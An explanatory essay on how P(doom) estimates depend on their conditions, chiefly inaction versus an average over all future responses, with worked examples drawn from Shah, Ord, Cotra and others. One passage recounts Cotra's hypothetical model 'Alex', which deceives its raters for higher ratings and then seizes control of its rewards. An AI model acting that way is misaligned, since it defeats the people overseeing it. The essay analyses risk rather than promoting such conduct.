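# P(doom) given inaction, or over all future actions: what the estimates are conditioned on and how that changes the number

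## What P(doom) means and what it can be conditioned on

P(doom) is a person's probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who give an estimate usually have one of two dangers in mind. An AI system far more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended, or people might use such a system against one another on a scale from which civilisation could not recover. Publicly stated estimates range from 0% to more than 99.9%.

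None of these estimates is based on a record of past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the term, opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records. A P(doom) is one person's degree of belief about an event that can happen only once, so readers need to know what that person was imagining to interpret it.

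The term P(doom) probably first appeared on 25 May 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler, who was no alarmist, used it again in 2010 while arguing that an organisation that raises money to avert doom is a poor source for estimates of how likely doom is. Cosmos Institute describes the phrase as an inside joke of those years among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. A forum user who later searched for the phrase found nothing between Tyler's comments and late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion. The term became widely used in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Journalists then started asking for the number in interviews.

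Besides the condition, a P(doom) figure depends on the time period, which outcomes count as doom, and whether the speaker has taken other people's views into account. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who worry about AI to drop the term, partly because one speaker may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years and another the chance over 80 to 200 years. One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined two people who both think that AI will very likely take control away from humanity but doubt that it will kill everyone; the first reports 90% and the second 5%, because only the first counts loss of control as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that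 humanity goes extinct as a result of building it. An estimate can also be an inside view, which rests on the speaker's own reasoning alone, or an all-things-considered view, which gives weight to disagreement from other informed people. In June 2024 Hinton put his own impression at over 50% and his all-things-considered figure at 10–20%.

### Two figures under one name

Two people could agree on the outcome, the period and the kind of view and still mean different things by P(doom), because one assumes that nobody responds to the danger and the other does not. The first person's estimate is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true.

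A commuter catches an early train and sometimes forgets to set an alarm. Over 100 mornings, she forgets 20 times and misses the train on 10 of those mornings. On the other 80 mornings the alarm rings, and she misses the train on 4. Her probability of missing the train given no alarm is 10 out of 20, or 50%. This is written P(miss | no alarm), where the bar means "given". The general rule is to divide the probability that both things happen by the probability of the condition, which here is 10% divided by 20%. Her probability of missing the train on a morning picked at random, written P(miss), is 14 out of 100, or 14%. This figure already accounts for her usually setting the alarm.

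Both numbers are correct, but one is more than three times the other. Either could be the answer to how likely she is to miss her train, depending on whether the question is about her mornings as they actually go or about what happens when she takes no precaution.

The same two numbers exist for AI. Let D stand for existential catastrophe caused by AI.

- The inaction estimate, P(D | inaction), is the probability of catastrophe if a named group makes no further effort against the risk. The group might be one company, one government or everybody, and "no further effort" needs a baseline, an exact statement of whose behaviour stays fixed and at what level.
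- The overall estimate, P(D), is the probability of catastrophe averaged over everything people might do, with each course of action weighted by how likely it is. Doing nothing is one of those courses and counts for as much as its own probability allows.

P(doom) given inaction and P(doom) over all future actions are the same for someone who is certain that nobody will act, or who thinks action would make no difference. The estimate given inaction is higher for anyone who expects some action and expects it to help.

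People often confuse conditioning on inaction with conditioning on the technology being built. King also listed, among the things people mean by P(doom), the probability of dying soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across the board) and the probability of dying soon after the arrival of superintelligence (a system far more capable than people). These probabilities are conditional on somebody building the technology, but they leave open whether anybody tries to make it safe, whether governments regulate it and whether those efforts succeed. An estimate can have both conditions, as in P(D | superintelligence, inaction), only one, or neither.

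### How the dispute arose

In a 2024 reply to King's post, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who writes often on AI risk, agreed that the term was ambiguous and added an ambiguity King had not named. P(doom), he wrote, "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk". He thought the probability might be a lot lower under an effective global system of AI regulation than if people do nothing. Leaving this out did harm, in his view, because listeners come to hear the number as a fixed fact of nature, when human behaviour could push it up or down quite dramatically.

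In 2026 a participant in another LessWrong discussion of the term suggested instead that people's P(doom) is often really P(D | inaction). In the participant's view, people picture the technology developing without considering how others would discuss the danger and react to it, then report the result as though they had averaged over every likely response.

These two complaints describe different mistakes. In Miller's account, the number is unconditional, and the listener isn't told how high it would be with regulation and how high without it. In the later commenter's account, the number is conditional on inaction, and the speaker hasn't noticed. If Miller is right about a given speaker, the figure already includes that speaker's guess about regulation, so a listener who lowers it because they expect governments to act counts the same response twice. If the later commenter is right, the listener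 should lower it, because the speaker never allowed for a response.

Neither of them said how many people make each mistake, but both kinds of estimate are easy to find among people who write about AI risk. One LessWrong writer put the chance at about 0.8 if nobody attempts alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. This is an inaction estimate with its condition stated, and the writer cautioned that it was counterfactual and had not had much thought. A participant in the 2026 discussion insisted that his belief already accounted for whatever he could change by his own actions. An overall estimate should treat future actions this way, though he was describing only his own.

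The clearest cases are people who call their P(doom) low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. The author whose post began the 2026 discussion had met several. These people say racing ahead would be extremely dangerous, so their estimate given inaction must be high. But they report their overall estimate, and someone who hears only that number will conclude that they think racing ahead is fairly safe.

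One participant in that discussion saw little use in the distinction, since hardly any individual can change the overall probability and a person's estimate is therefore practically the same whatever that person does. But the same participant agreed that international action would lower the odds substantially. P(D | inaction) usually refers to inaction by governments and companies, not by an individual.

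### What a public list of figures records

In autumn 2026, one public list of P(doom) figures covered 39 researchers, executives, writers and other well-known people. Thirteen entries had explanatory notes. Two notes clarify the outcome, two give the period, and four describe in words a number that the speaker left vague or close to zero (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks doom less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out). One records that a figure has risen, and another lists the components of an estimate. Two tie the figure to the arrival of some form of advanced AI, as Christiano's entry also does in passing. Only one is about what people will do about the danger.

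When an estimate has no note about its condition, the speaker may well have stated one in an interview and the compilers left it out. The list puts the estimate of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, at 70–80%. Readers can't tell from the list whether they disagree about how dangerous the technology is or about how well the world will respond to it.

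Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave one of the estimates conditioned on the technology. In a post on X, he expressed his personal uncertainty as a 50% chance of doom if somebody creates superintelligence, or P(D | superintelligence). To get an overall estimate, one has to multiply this by the probability that superintelligence arrives and add any risk from weaker systems. If superintelligence had an even chance of arriving and weaker systems posed no risk, the overall estimate would be 25%.

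Irving's condition, that superintelligence has been built, also excludes every future in which people avoid the danger by choosing not to build it. The figure still includes the effects of other responses, such as better safety research or close supervision of the finished system. It therefore assumes that one kind of response has failed and averages over the rest, which makes it neither an inaction estimate nor an overall one.

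The list gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but the entry is misleading without its note. In 2022 he supposed, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI would arrive very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. The range describes which opinions he considered reasonable under that assumption, not his own probability of catastrophe.

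In July 2023, Bengio gave an estimate of 20% and explained part of his reasoning. He started from a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second probability is conditional on the first event, the product is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the figure. Perhaps it was the chance that people defend themselves successfully, which would make 20% something like an overall estimate. It could equally have been the chance that an attack, even an unopposed one, falls short of catastrophe.

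The only entry that deals with human response is from the developer known as 15, who founded the speech-synthesis site 15.ai. On 9 September 2026, amid excitement over an AI-generated mathematical proof, 15 posted a P(doom) of under 1% and said it had not changed much. 15 didn't specify an outcome, period or condition until the next day, when a second post explained that the figure was the probability of AI making humans extinct by 2100. It was low because 15 expected people to keep finding ways to intervene, however capable AI became. This is an unusually explicit overall estimate, but we can't infer from it what 15's estimate would be if nobody intervened, which could be 2% or 90%.

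A gap that large would undermine even the modest use that defenders of P(doom) claim for it. The forum post *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a quick way to sort people who build AI at the leading companies. Someone who answers below 1% has probably not met the arguments and needs to hear them, while someone who answers 80% accepts the general picture and can move on to discussing what a person in that job should do. This rough sorting will work for many people whichever of the two figures they give, since 40% and 70% lead to the same conversation. But an engineer who reasoned as 15 does could know the arguments thoroughly, believe that unchecked AI would very probably end in disaster, and still answer "under 1%".

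## What counts as inaction

If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, inaction would be easy to picture. Nobody would launch a spacecraft to deflect it, and it would hit on the calculated date. Inaction would leave the danger unchanged because the danger does not depend on anyone's work.

People who talk about P(doom) given inaction mean that companies keep training larger models while some other group, which might have made the result safe or prevented it, does nothing. If everyone who works on advanced AI also did nothing from tomorrow, nobody would train another model. The probability of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would then fall almost to zero, because people have to build superintelligence before it can cause one.

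### Five baselines

"Inaction" can mean at least five different baselines, which differ in who keeps working and who stops. The table uses invented numbers for one person to show how the estimate under each baseline compares with their overall estimate of 20%.

| Baseline | Who does what | Change from the overall estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | Developers stop | Down, almost to zero | Under 1% |
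| No safety work at all | Developers carry on; nobody researches safety, supervises AI systems or regulates them | Up, usually to the highest of the five | 60% |
| Effort stays at today's level | Developers carry on; safety researchers and regulators do as much as they do now and no more | Up, if the speaker expects effort to grow | 35% |
| One community adds nothing | The named community stops; companies, governments and everyone else can still respond | Up, by whatever the community would have achieved and nobody else replaces | 24% |
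| One person does nothing | That person stops; everyone else can still respond | Hardly any | 20% |

The person in the example could honestly answer "60%", "35%" or "24%" when asked how likely catastrophe is without further action, even though their beliefs stay the same. Listeners who heard different answers would form different impressions of how worried the person is.

Holding effort at today's level is also called business as usual, and the philosopher Toby Ord has given an estimate on that condition. The condition has to specify a date and how effort is measured. If spending on AI triples while the number of safety researchers stays the same, effort has stayed level by headcount but fallen by two-thirds as a share of spending. Whether a business-as-usual estimate is higher or lower than an overall estimate depends on how the speaker expects effort to change. Someone who thinks governments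 and companies will soon lose interest in safety will have a lower business-as-usual estimate, because they expect effort to fall below today's level.

If only one community stops working on the problem, other people may do more. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, expected in 2019 that hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on it nearer the time. He also doubted that the AI research community would put much effort into making systems safe and reliable until strong outside or commercial pressure forced it to. The more of the missing work a speaker expects others to do, the closer their estimate given that community's inaction will be to their overall estimate.

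### Rohin Shah's 90%

People who repeated a 2019 estimate by Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped most of its conditions. The original is in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the transcript of a 6 August interview by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, but said this felt far too confident given that nobody can predict the future.

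He explained who "us" was only near the end of the conversation. He imagined the AI safety field vanishing but its past work remaining, along with conscientious AI researchers never influenced by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) or the rationalist community. He thought things would still be fine because people would notice failures and correct them, and he said his 90% was for this scenario.

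In the table's terms, one community stops and everyone else keeps responding. Shah's confidence rested largely on those other people. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and he expected researchers to fix the causes instead of patching the symptoms. He cited fairness as a precedent, since a great deal of research followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. He also thought that institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. Subtracting his 90% from 100% therefore doesn't give his probability of catastrophe if nobody responds, because the 90% depends on these responses.

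The 90% also covers only the danger from AI systems that try to achieve goals that are not our own, according to a note added to the transcript at Shah's request. In the same conversation, he described people slowly handing the economy over to AI systems until they have little say in it, and called this effectively an existential risk. The remaining 10% excludes that risk, as well as the risk of people using AI against one another.

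AI Impacts published three short versions of Shah's estimate. The summary printed above the transcript includes both conditions: extinction does not happen "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists", and the danger is AI working against humans. (Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the far future.) It adds that Shah had not yet accounted for other researchers' opinions, which makes the figure an inside view. Shah later called this summary the best wording in circulation.

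On 31 October 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". This wording leaves out the longtermists, so a reader will naturally suppose that nobody intervenes at all, and "safe" sounds as though it covers misuse and a gradual loss of control. The post did link to the transcript. The following April, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) grouped Shah with Gleave, Paul Christiano and two others as researchers relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely. That post doesn't give the 90% figure or explain what "default" leaves out.

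Readers complained about both problems. One listed the different wordings and asked which was right. Shah answered that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. Another reader thought "optimism" and "safety by default" would mislead people about researchers who put the chance of extinction at around 10%. This reader recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

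### What people mean by "default"

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he said he knew of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He found it plausible enough to justify significant effort, but did not expect it.

In the 2019 interview, he used "default" to mean a world without one community, where other people would still fix problems. In 2025 he used it to mean the outcome one should predict from the way companies train AI, unless some argument shows otherwise. He treated the expectation that people would foresee many of the problems and deal with them as a separate reason for thinking things would go well.

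In his written introduction, the host, Rob Wiblin, added a third condition. He contrasted Shah with most people in AI safety, who think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically different goals "without a massive effort". But Shah's optimism depends partly on effort. He thinks the ordinary alignment techniques already in use at AI companies will probably be enough, and his own team does some of that work. He could agree that AI would be dangerous if all of that work stopped.

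His career also makes the 2019 condition hard to reuse. Bergal described him then as a prominent member of the effective altruism community. Anyone repeating the estimate today would have to decide whether Google DeepMind's safety team is removed along with the rest of the field, and whether work done since 2019 counts as the "additional intervention" that the original figure excluded or as past work that remains.

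Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Holden Karnofsky, put her condition in a title. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over from humanity if three assumptions hold:

- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity.
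- One training method, in which people rate a single large model's work on many kinds of task, goes on producing more capable models as companies scale it up.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

To explain the danger, Ajeya Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex. Alex's raters make mistakes, so it earns the highest ratings by behaving well most of the time and deceiving them when that raises its ratings. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and they change the world faster than people can follow. Alex can then do better by seizing control of its own rewards than by pleasing anyone.

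Cotra had found that conversations about AI takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether they would build such systems at all. She adopted the assumptions about racing and safety effort to fix the answers, not because she believed them, so that she could first work out what would happen with only basic precautions. Quoting "more likely than not" as her forecast leaves out her uncertainty about how people would respond.

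Cotra's baseline still includes a lot of safety work. Magma trains Alex not to produce prejudiced speech or accidentally delete an entire codebase, and Cotra pointed out that a model without such measures would not be commercially or politically viable. This makes the second baseline in the table hard to imagine. A company that did nothing about safety would have trouble selling its models and might have less money to build the next ones, so one cannot assume that development would continue at the same pace without any safety work.

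Part of the gap between Shah's 10% and Cotra's "more likely than not" comes from their baselines. Shah assumed that researchers would find the causes of failures and fix them. In Cotra's story, Magma responds to a failed attempt at seizing control by giving Alex a large penalty and carrying on. But the two would probably disagree even if they used the same baseline. When Wiblin raised Cotra's argument in the 2025 interview, Shah accepted that companies could easily train an AI to deceive people by accident. But he thought they would reward it for results over a week or a month at most, so it would most likely learn to grab rewards within that time. Taking over the world only makes sense for an AI with much longer-range goals.

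Karnofsky has used two baselines. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he claims that disaster is likely by default, "in the absence of specific countermeasures", if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. But in *Success without dignity* (2023), he gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even in what he calls a "minimal-dignity" future, where the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no highly surprising insights. The phrase alludes to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought survival so unlikely that people should aim to die with dignity instead.

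These two claims are compatible, because companies may adopt countermeasures for their own reasons. Karnofsky imagined them training AI "watchdogs" to find dangers in other AI systems, or searching hard for bad behaviour because it could lead to lawsuits. He also thought that aligning AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy. His baseline is milder than Shah's, since the safety field keeps working at its 2023 size instead of vanishing. His "more than 10%" is a minimum for the chance of avoiding takeover, so it should not be reported as a 90% chance of doom.

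*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also states its condition in its title, but here the condition is that someone builds superintelligence. The claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, whether or not the builders make the kind of safety effort that companies make today. For Yudkowsky and Soares, inaction means failing to stop the building. The action they recommend is the first baseline in the table, which hardly anyone means by inaction.

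One reason to talk about default outcomes is that human responses are hard to predict. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, thought that nobody could be very confident about events between now and superintelligence, and suggested that a similar intuition leads MIRI to discuss "default outcomes". Karnofsky compared his approach to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. Separating these questions is sensible, as long as nobody treats the default outcome as a forecast of what will happen.

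### Whether inaction is the worst case

The inaction estimate is an upper bound only if no response ever increases the risk, and it is at least as high as the overall estimate only if responses reduce the risk on average. Neither condition holds for the baseline in which nobody builds, since almost any other course is more dangerous. For the other baselines, it depends on what the responses do.

Safety work can increase the risk by speeding up development. If a model needs basic safety measures before it can be sold, better measures bring in revenue that pays for more powerful models. Shah told Wiblin that practical alignment research, which studies faults in current models and tries to predict those of the next few, looks very similar to research on making AI more capable. He was arguing that AI systems able to speed up one could speed up the other, but the similarity also means a discovery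 in one field may be useful in the other. The best reply draws on Cotra's distinction between everyday safety and protection against takeover. Companies have a commercial reason to fix everyday faults whether or not anyone worries about extinction, so a worried researcher who helps them probably adds little speed. Work aimed specifically at takeover does less to help sell a product.

A safety measure can also hide the danger it was meant to remove. In Cotra's story, Magma penalises Alex for trying to seize control. This probably makes Alex more patient and calculating, so researchers find it harder to see further warning signs. Karnofsky was more hopeful about a related method. He thought developers might undo a good deal of misalignment by deliberately provoking bad behaviour during training and correcting it. Neither had tested such a method on a system capable of taking over, so even the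 direction of its effect is uncertain.

Expert advice on what is safe has already reversed at least once. According to Shah, two or three years before the interview many people wanted developers to train models on more writing about alignment, so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such material out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI, or learn which safeguards it would have to evade. Shah used this example to argue against binding safety commitments, which could have forced a company to continue a practice its own researchers had come to think harmful. He also worried about promises to share information with outside evaluators, because an organisation with weaker security than Google's might leak details of how AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

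The change of opinion about training data is evidence that well-meant measures can be mistaken, though Shah cited no measured harm from this one. It is also evidence that researchers can notice a mistake and change course within a few years. Shah concluded that companies should stay flexible and that outside experts should inspect them closely, not that people should do less about safety.

One risk of slowing down is that safety standards may restrain careful companies while careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky called this danger serious, but argued that careless companies could struggle to attract talented staff and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards too. He added that voluntary standards may later become law. An international treaty would stop the overtaking if every country complied, but its critics doubt that every country would.

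A pause could also backfire if computing power piled up in the meantime and developers then used it all at once, because sudden progress may be more dangerous. In 2019, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he had even less confidence in that number than in his 90%. But a pause also gives people time, and Cotra found her own scenario scarier than the slower course she expected because it left less time to develop safer training methods and experiment on earlier systems. Whether a pause raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on what people do during it and how suddenly development resumes.

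None of these examples shows that responses to AI risk do more harm than good overall. Karnofsky accepts that some worthwhile actions could make things worse, but he still believes that every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security helps. Even someone who agrees with him should not treat inaction as the worst case. Suppose a person puts the risk at 30% if governments do nothing, 20% if they respond well and 45% if they respond badly. If the chances of those three courses are 20%, 60% and 20%, the overall estimate is 27%, slightly below the inaction estimate, even though a bad response is much more dangerous than doing nothing. If good and bad responses each have a 40% chance instead, the overall estimate rises to 32%, above the inaction estimate.

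## Averaging over everything people might do

In the last example, where governments might do nothing, respond well or respond badly, the 27% is a weighted average. A 20% chance of doing nothing, multiplied by a risk of 30%, contributes 6 percentage points. A good response contributes 12 and a bad one 9. An overall estimate of P(doom) uses the same calculation, but covers the behaviour of everyone who could affect the outcome. Statisticians call the rule the law of total probability:

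P(D) = sum over a of P(a) × P(D | a)

- The letter a stands for one course of action, meaning everything that companies, governments, researchers and the public do during the period. The courses on the list must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them comes true.
- P(a) is the probability that people take that course. These probabilities add up to 100%.
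- P(D | a) is the probability of catastrophe on learning that people took it.
- P(a) × P(D | a) is the probability that people take that course and catastrophe follows.

The rule works because people can take only one of the courses, so adding the products counts each way of reaching a catastrophe once. For the commuter in the first section, the rule gives 20% × 50% plus 80% × 5%, the same 14% that came from counting her mornings.

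Nobody can list everything humanity might do about AI, so people sort the possibilities into a few groups. Each P(D | a) is therefore also an average, taken over the actions in its group. "Governments respond" could mean a treaty with inspectors or a voluntary code that companies ignore. Someone who comes to think the voluntary code is more likely than the treaty should raise their P(D | response), even if they have learned nothing new about how well either would work.

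### How far apart the two figures can be

The gap between an inaction estimate and an overall estimate is easiest to see with only two courses, inaction and a response. If p is the probability of a response, the probability of inaction is 1 − p, and the formula becomes:

P(D) = (1 − p) × P(D | inaction) + p × P(D | response)

Subtracting both sides from P(D | inaction) gives:

P(D | inaction) − P(D) = p × [P(D | inaction) − P(D | response)]

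The overall estimate is lower than the estimate given inaction by the chance of a response times the risk that the response removes. If someone puts the risk at 40% given inaction and 10% given a response, the response removes 30 percentage points of risk. If they also think a response is 70% likely, their overall estimate is 21 points below 40%, or 19%.

The formula also limits the ratio of the inaction estimate to the overall estimate. Even if a response removed all of the risk, the overall estimate would still include the risk from futures in which nobody responds. If someone thinks a response is 50% likely, their inaction estimate can be at most twice their overall estimate. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred times.

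### Toby Ord's one in six and one in three

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting every source of risk from asteroids to AI. He wrote that this figure took into account that people would probably make substantial efforts to address the growing risks, and that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

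Ord gave the higher number, about one in three, in an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would probably remove one before pulling the trigger, and could more or less remove both if they organized themselves well.

Ord preferred the lower figure for two reasons. In the book, he argues that the business-as-usual figure would mislead readers by overstating the chance that a catastrophe will happen. In the interview, he added that business as usual is hard to define, because it could mean that trends stay at the same level or that they continue in the same direction. He said that a best guess at whether something will happen avoids this problem and is what people normally mean by a probability.

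In the same interview, he suggested that perhaps the higher figure, one in three, should be the headline after all, since it is roughly the difference between business as usual and what humanity could achieve with a really good response. That makes it the better measure of how much there is to gain from acting, though it would mislead someone who wants a forecast.

The lower figure is the one that spread. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews opens with the one-in-six chance and a reference to Russian roulette, without giving the higher figure. 80,000 Hours also introduced the interview with one in six, describing it as the chance of humanity being "extinguished" this century. Ord's definition is broader because it includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers.

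#### What the two figures leave open

Ord's two numbers don't determine how likely he thought a response was, or how much risk he thought would remain after one. Treating the future as a choice between business as usual and one serious response, the gap formula requires the chance of a response, times the risk it removes, to equal one in six. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| Chance of a serious response | Risk if people respond | Risk if they don't | Overall estimate |
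|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 5.6% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The chance of a serious response must be at least 50%, because otherwise the overall estimate would exceed one in six even if the response were perfect. Chances between 50% and 100% have very different practical implications. If the top row is right, governments will certainly take the problem seriously, so campaigning for them to do so is pointless, and the remaining danger is that their response falls short. Any serious response is enough if the bottom row is right, and the danger is that there won't be one.

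Ord's own picture had at least three courses of action, in which people remove no bullets, one or both. The risks would be about one in three, one in six and close to zero, respectively. If the best and worst courses are equally likely, the overall estimate is about one in six, however likely the middle course is. Two people could therefore both report Ord's figure while disagreeing about what humanity will probably do. One might think it 90% likely that humanity removes exactly one bullet, while the other puts that at 10% and splits the rest equally between removing none and removing both.

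Ord's business-as-usual figure of one in three is a P(doom) given inaction for all dangers together, and he gave no such figure for AI alone. His overall estimate for AI was 10%, which he explained as a 50% chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Assuming that responses make none of the dangers worse, the business-as-usual figure for AI has to lie between 10%, if all the expected effort went into other dangers, and about 27%, if all of it went into AI. If people's efforts halve every risk equally, it would be 20%. When the interviewers asked Ord what efforts he had in mind, he talked about AI and engineered pandemics, so 10% is unlikely.

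It is also unclear what the 10% covers. *The Precipice* labels the risk "unaligned artificial intelligence", and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the book's table, could not establish whether this includes people misusing AI or slowly handing power over to it. The post also quotes Ord's warning that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is more than the factor of two between his overall and business-as-usual totals. The ratio between those totals can still be useful to know, because much of this uncertainty applies to both. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than Ord thought, both should fall. The ratio depends on what people do and how much it helps.

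#### Why Ord expected a response

Ord told the interviewers he expected people to become convinced of the danger as AI and biotechnology matured, because there would be signs of the technologies' power that nobody could ignore, and probably near misses. He also thought the case for protecting humanity's future was compelling when argued well, and hoped it would win support before any near miss.

In his reasoning, the chance of a response depends on how large the danger is. If AI is very dangerous, there should be more warnings and more people should act, whereas if it is fairly safe, people may do little and come to no harm. Learning that governments had responded strongly would therefore be only partly good news, because something had probably alarmed them.

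In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates after four years. He gave no new numbers for either condition, but said that none of his estimates had moved very far and that the overall picture for AI was mixed. He also described several events that bear on how people respond to large dangers.

Covid tested whether a frightening event leads people to prepare for the next one. Countries united at first, but within months they were politically divided again. Many specialists had expected governments to overspend on preventing pandemics for a while and then lose interest. Ord says that even the initial overspending never happened, with disappointing spending in the UK and worse in the US. He also thought it very plausible that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, yet research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before.

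The response to AI was quicker. Within about 16 months, the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, leading scientists warned of extinction from AI, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at an international summit on AI safety. The US and UK each set up an AI safety institute. Over the same period, the race to build advanced AI spread from a few specialist laboratories to some of the world's largest companies. Ord thought this would lead to riskier releases and opposition to regulation.

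Developments like these can cancel out, so P(doom) can stay the same despite large changes in how likely people are to act and how much their actions would help. For example, if the chance of a serious response rises from 60% to 80%, while the risk remaining after a response rises from 5.6% to 12.5%, the overall estimate stays at one in six. Ord did not split his estimate this way.

### Low estimates from people who expect caution

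People who agree on every conditional probability can still report very different totals. Two researchers might both put the risk at 60% if companies race to build superintelligence and 10% if they slow down. If one thinks slowing down is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, the first will report 15% and the second 55%, only because they disagree about what companies will do. A third researcher, who thinks the risk is 15% whatever anybody does, would report the same number as the first but disagree that slowing down would help.

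The first researcher resembles the people described in the 2026 LessWrong post, who call their P(doom) low because they don't believe humanity would be foolish enough to race ahead. This position is consistent, but it requires a great deal of confidence that people won't race. By the formula, the overall estimate can't be smaller than the chance of racing times the risk if people race. Someone who puts the risk if people race at 80% and reports an overall 5% must therefore think the chance of racing is at most 6.25%, even if slowing down would make AI perfectly safe. To report 1%, they must put that chance at 1.25% or less.

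The history of asteroid defence somewhat supports that confidence. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. The US Congress then backed a search with bipartisan support. By 2020, Ord said, astronomers believed they had found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across that pass near the Earth, and about 95% of the 920 or so between 1 and 10 kilometres. Rob Wiblin suggested that the search went well because one country could afford to do it alone. Slowing AI down would be harder, since several countries and companies would have to give up something they badly want.

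An optimist can also go wrong by using a phrase like "slow down" in two senses. The optimist might say there is a 90% chance that people slow down, counting every kind of delay, including token ones. But the optimist might then picture a well-run worldwide pause when estimating the risk from AI in that case, and say 2%. If racing carries an 80% risk, the total is about 10%. If only a third of those slowdowns are well-run worldwide pauses and the rest leave a 60% risk, the total should be about 45%. The optimist can avoid this mistake by estimating serious and token pauses separately.

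### Whether human choices can have probabilities

An overall estimate needs a probability for each course of action, and some people deny that anybody can assign one. Climate scientists have argued about this for 25 years. Future temperatures depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and emissions depend on choices people have not yet made about policy, technology and how to live.

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions during the 21st century. It declined to say how likely any of them was or to name a best guess. The IPCC wrote that uncertainty about whatever the analysis leaves out cannot be quantified, even in principle.

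The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001, and IPCC (2007) later summarised his position and the opposing one. Schneider wanted experts to assign the probabilities because decision-makers would otherwise invent their own without the established techniques for controlling bias. He later pointed out that telling a policymaker a meteorite can destroy the Earth is useless unless you also say how likely that is.

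Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, disagreed. They argued that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", in which experts don't know or can't agree on which models to use, what values to put into them and how the parts interact. Experts' probabilities under these conditions may misrepresent how little they know. Others have added that a single set of probabilities can distract people from the full range of options.

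Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. In July 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper needed probabilities to estimate future warming. The IPCC had given none, so they treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely and got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

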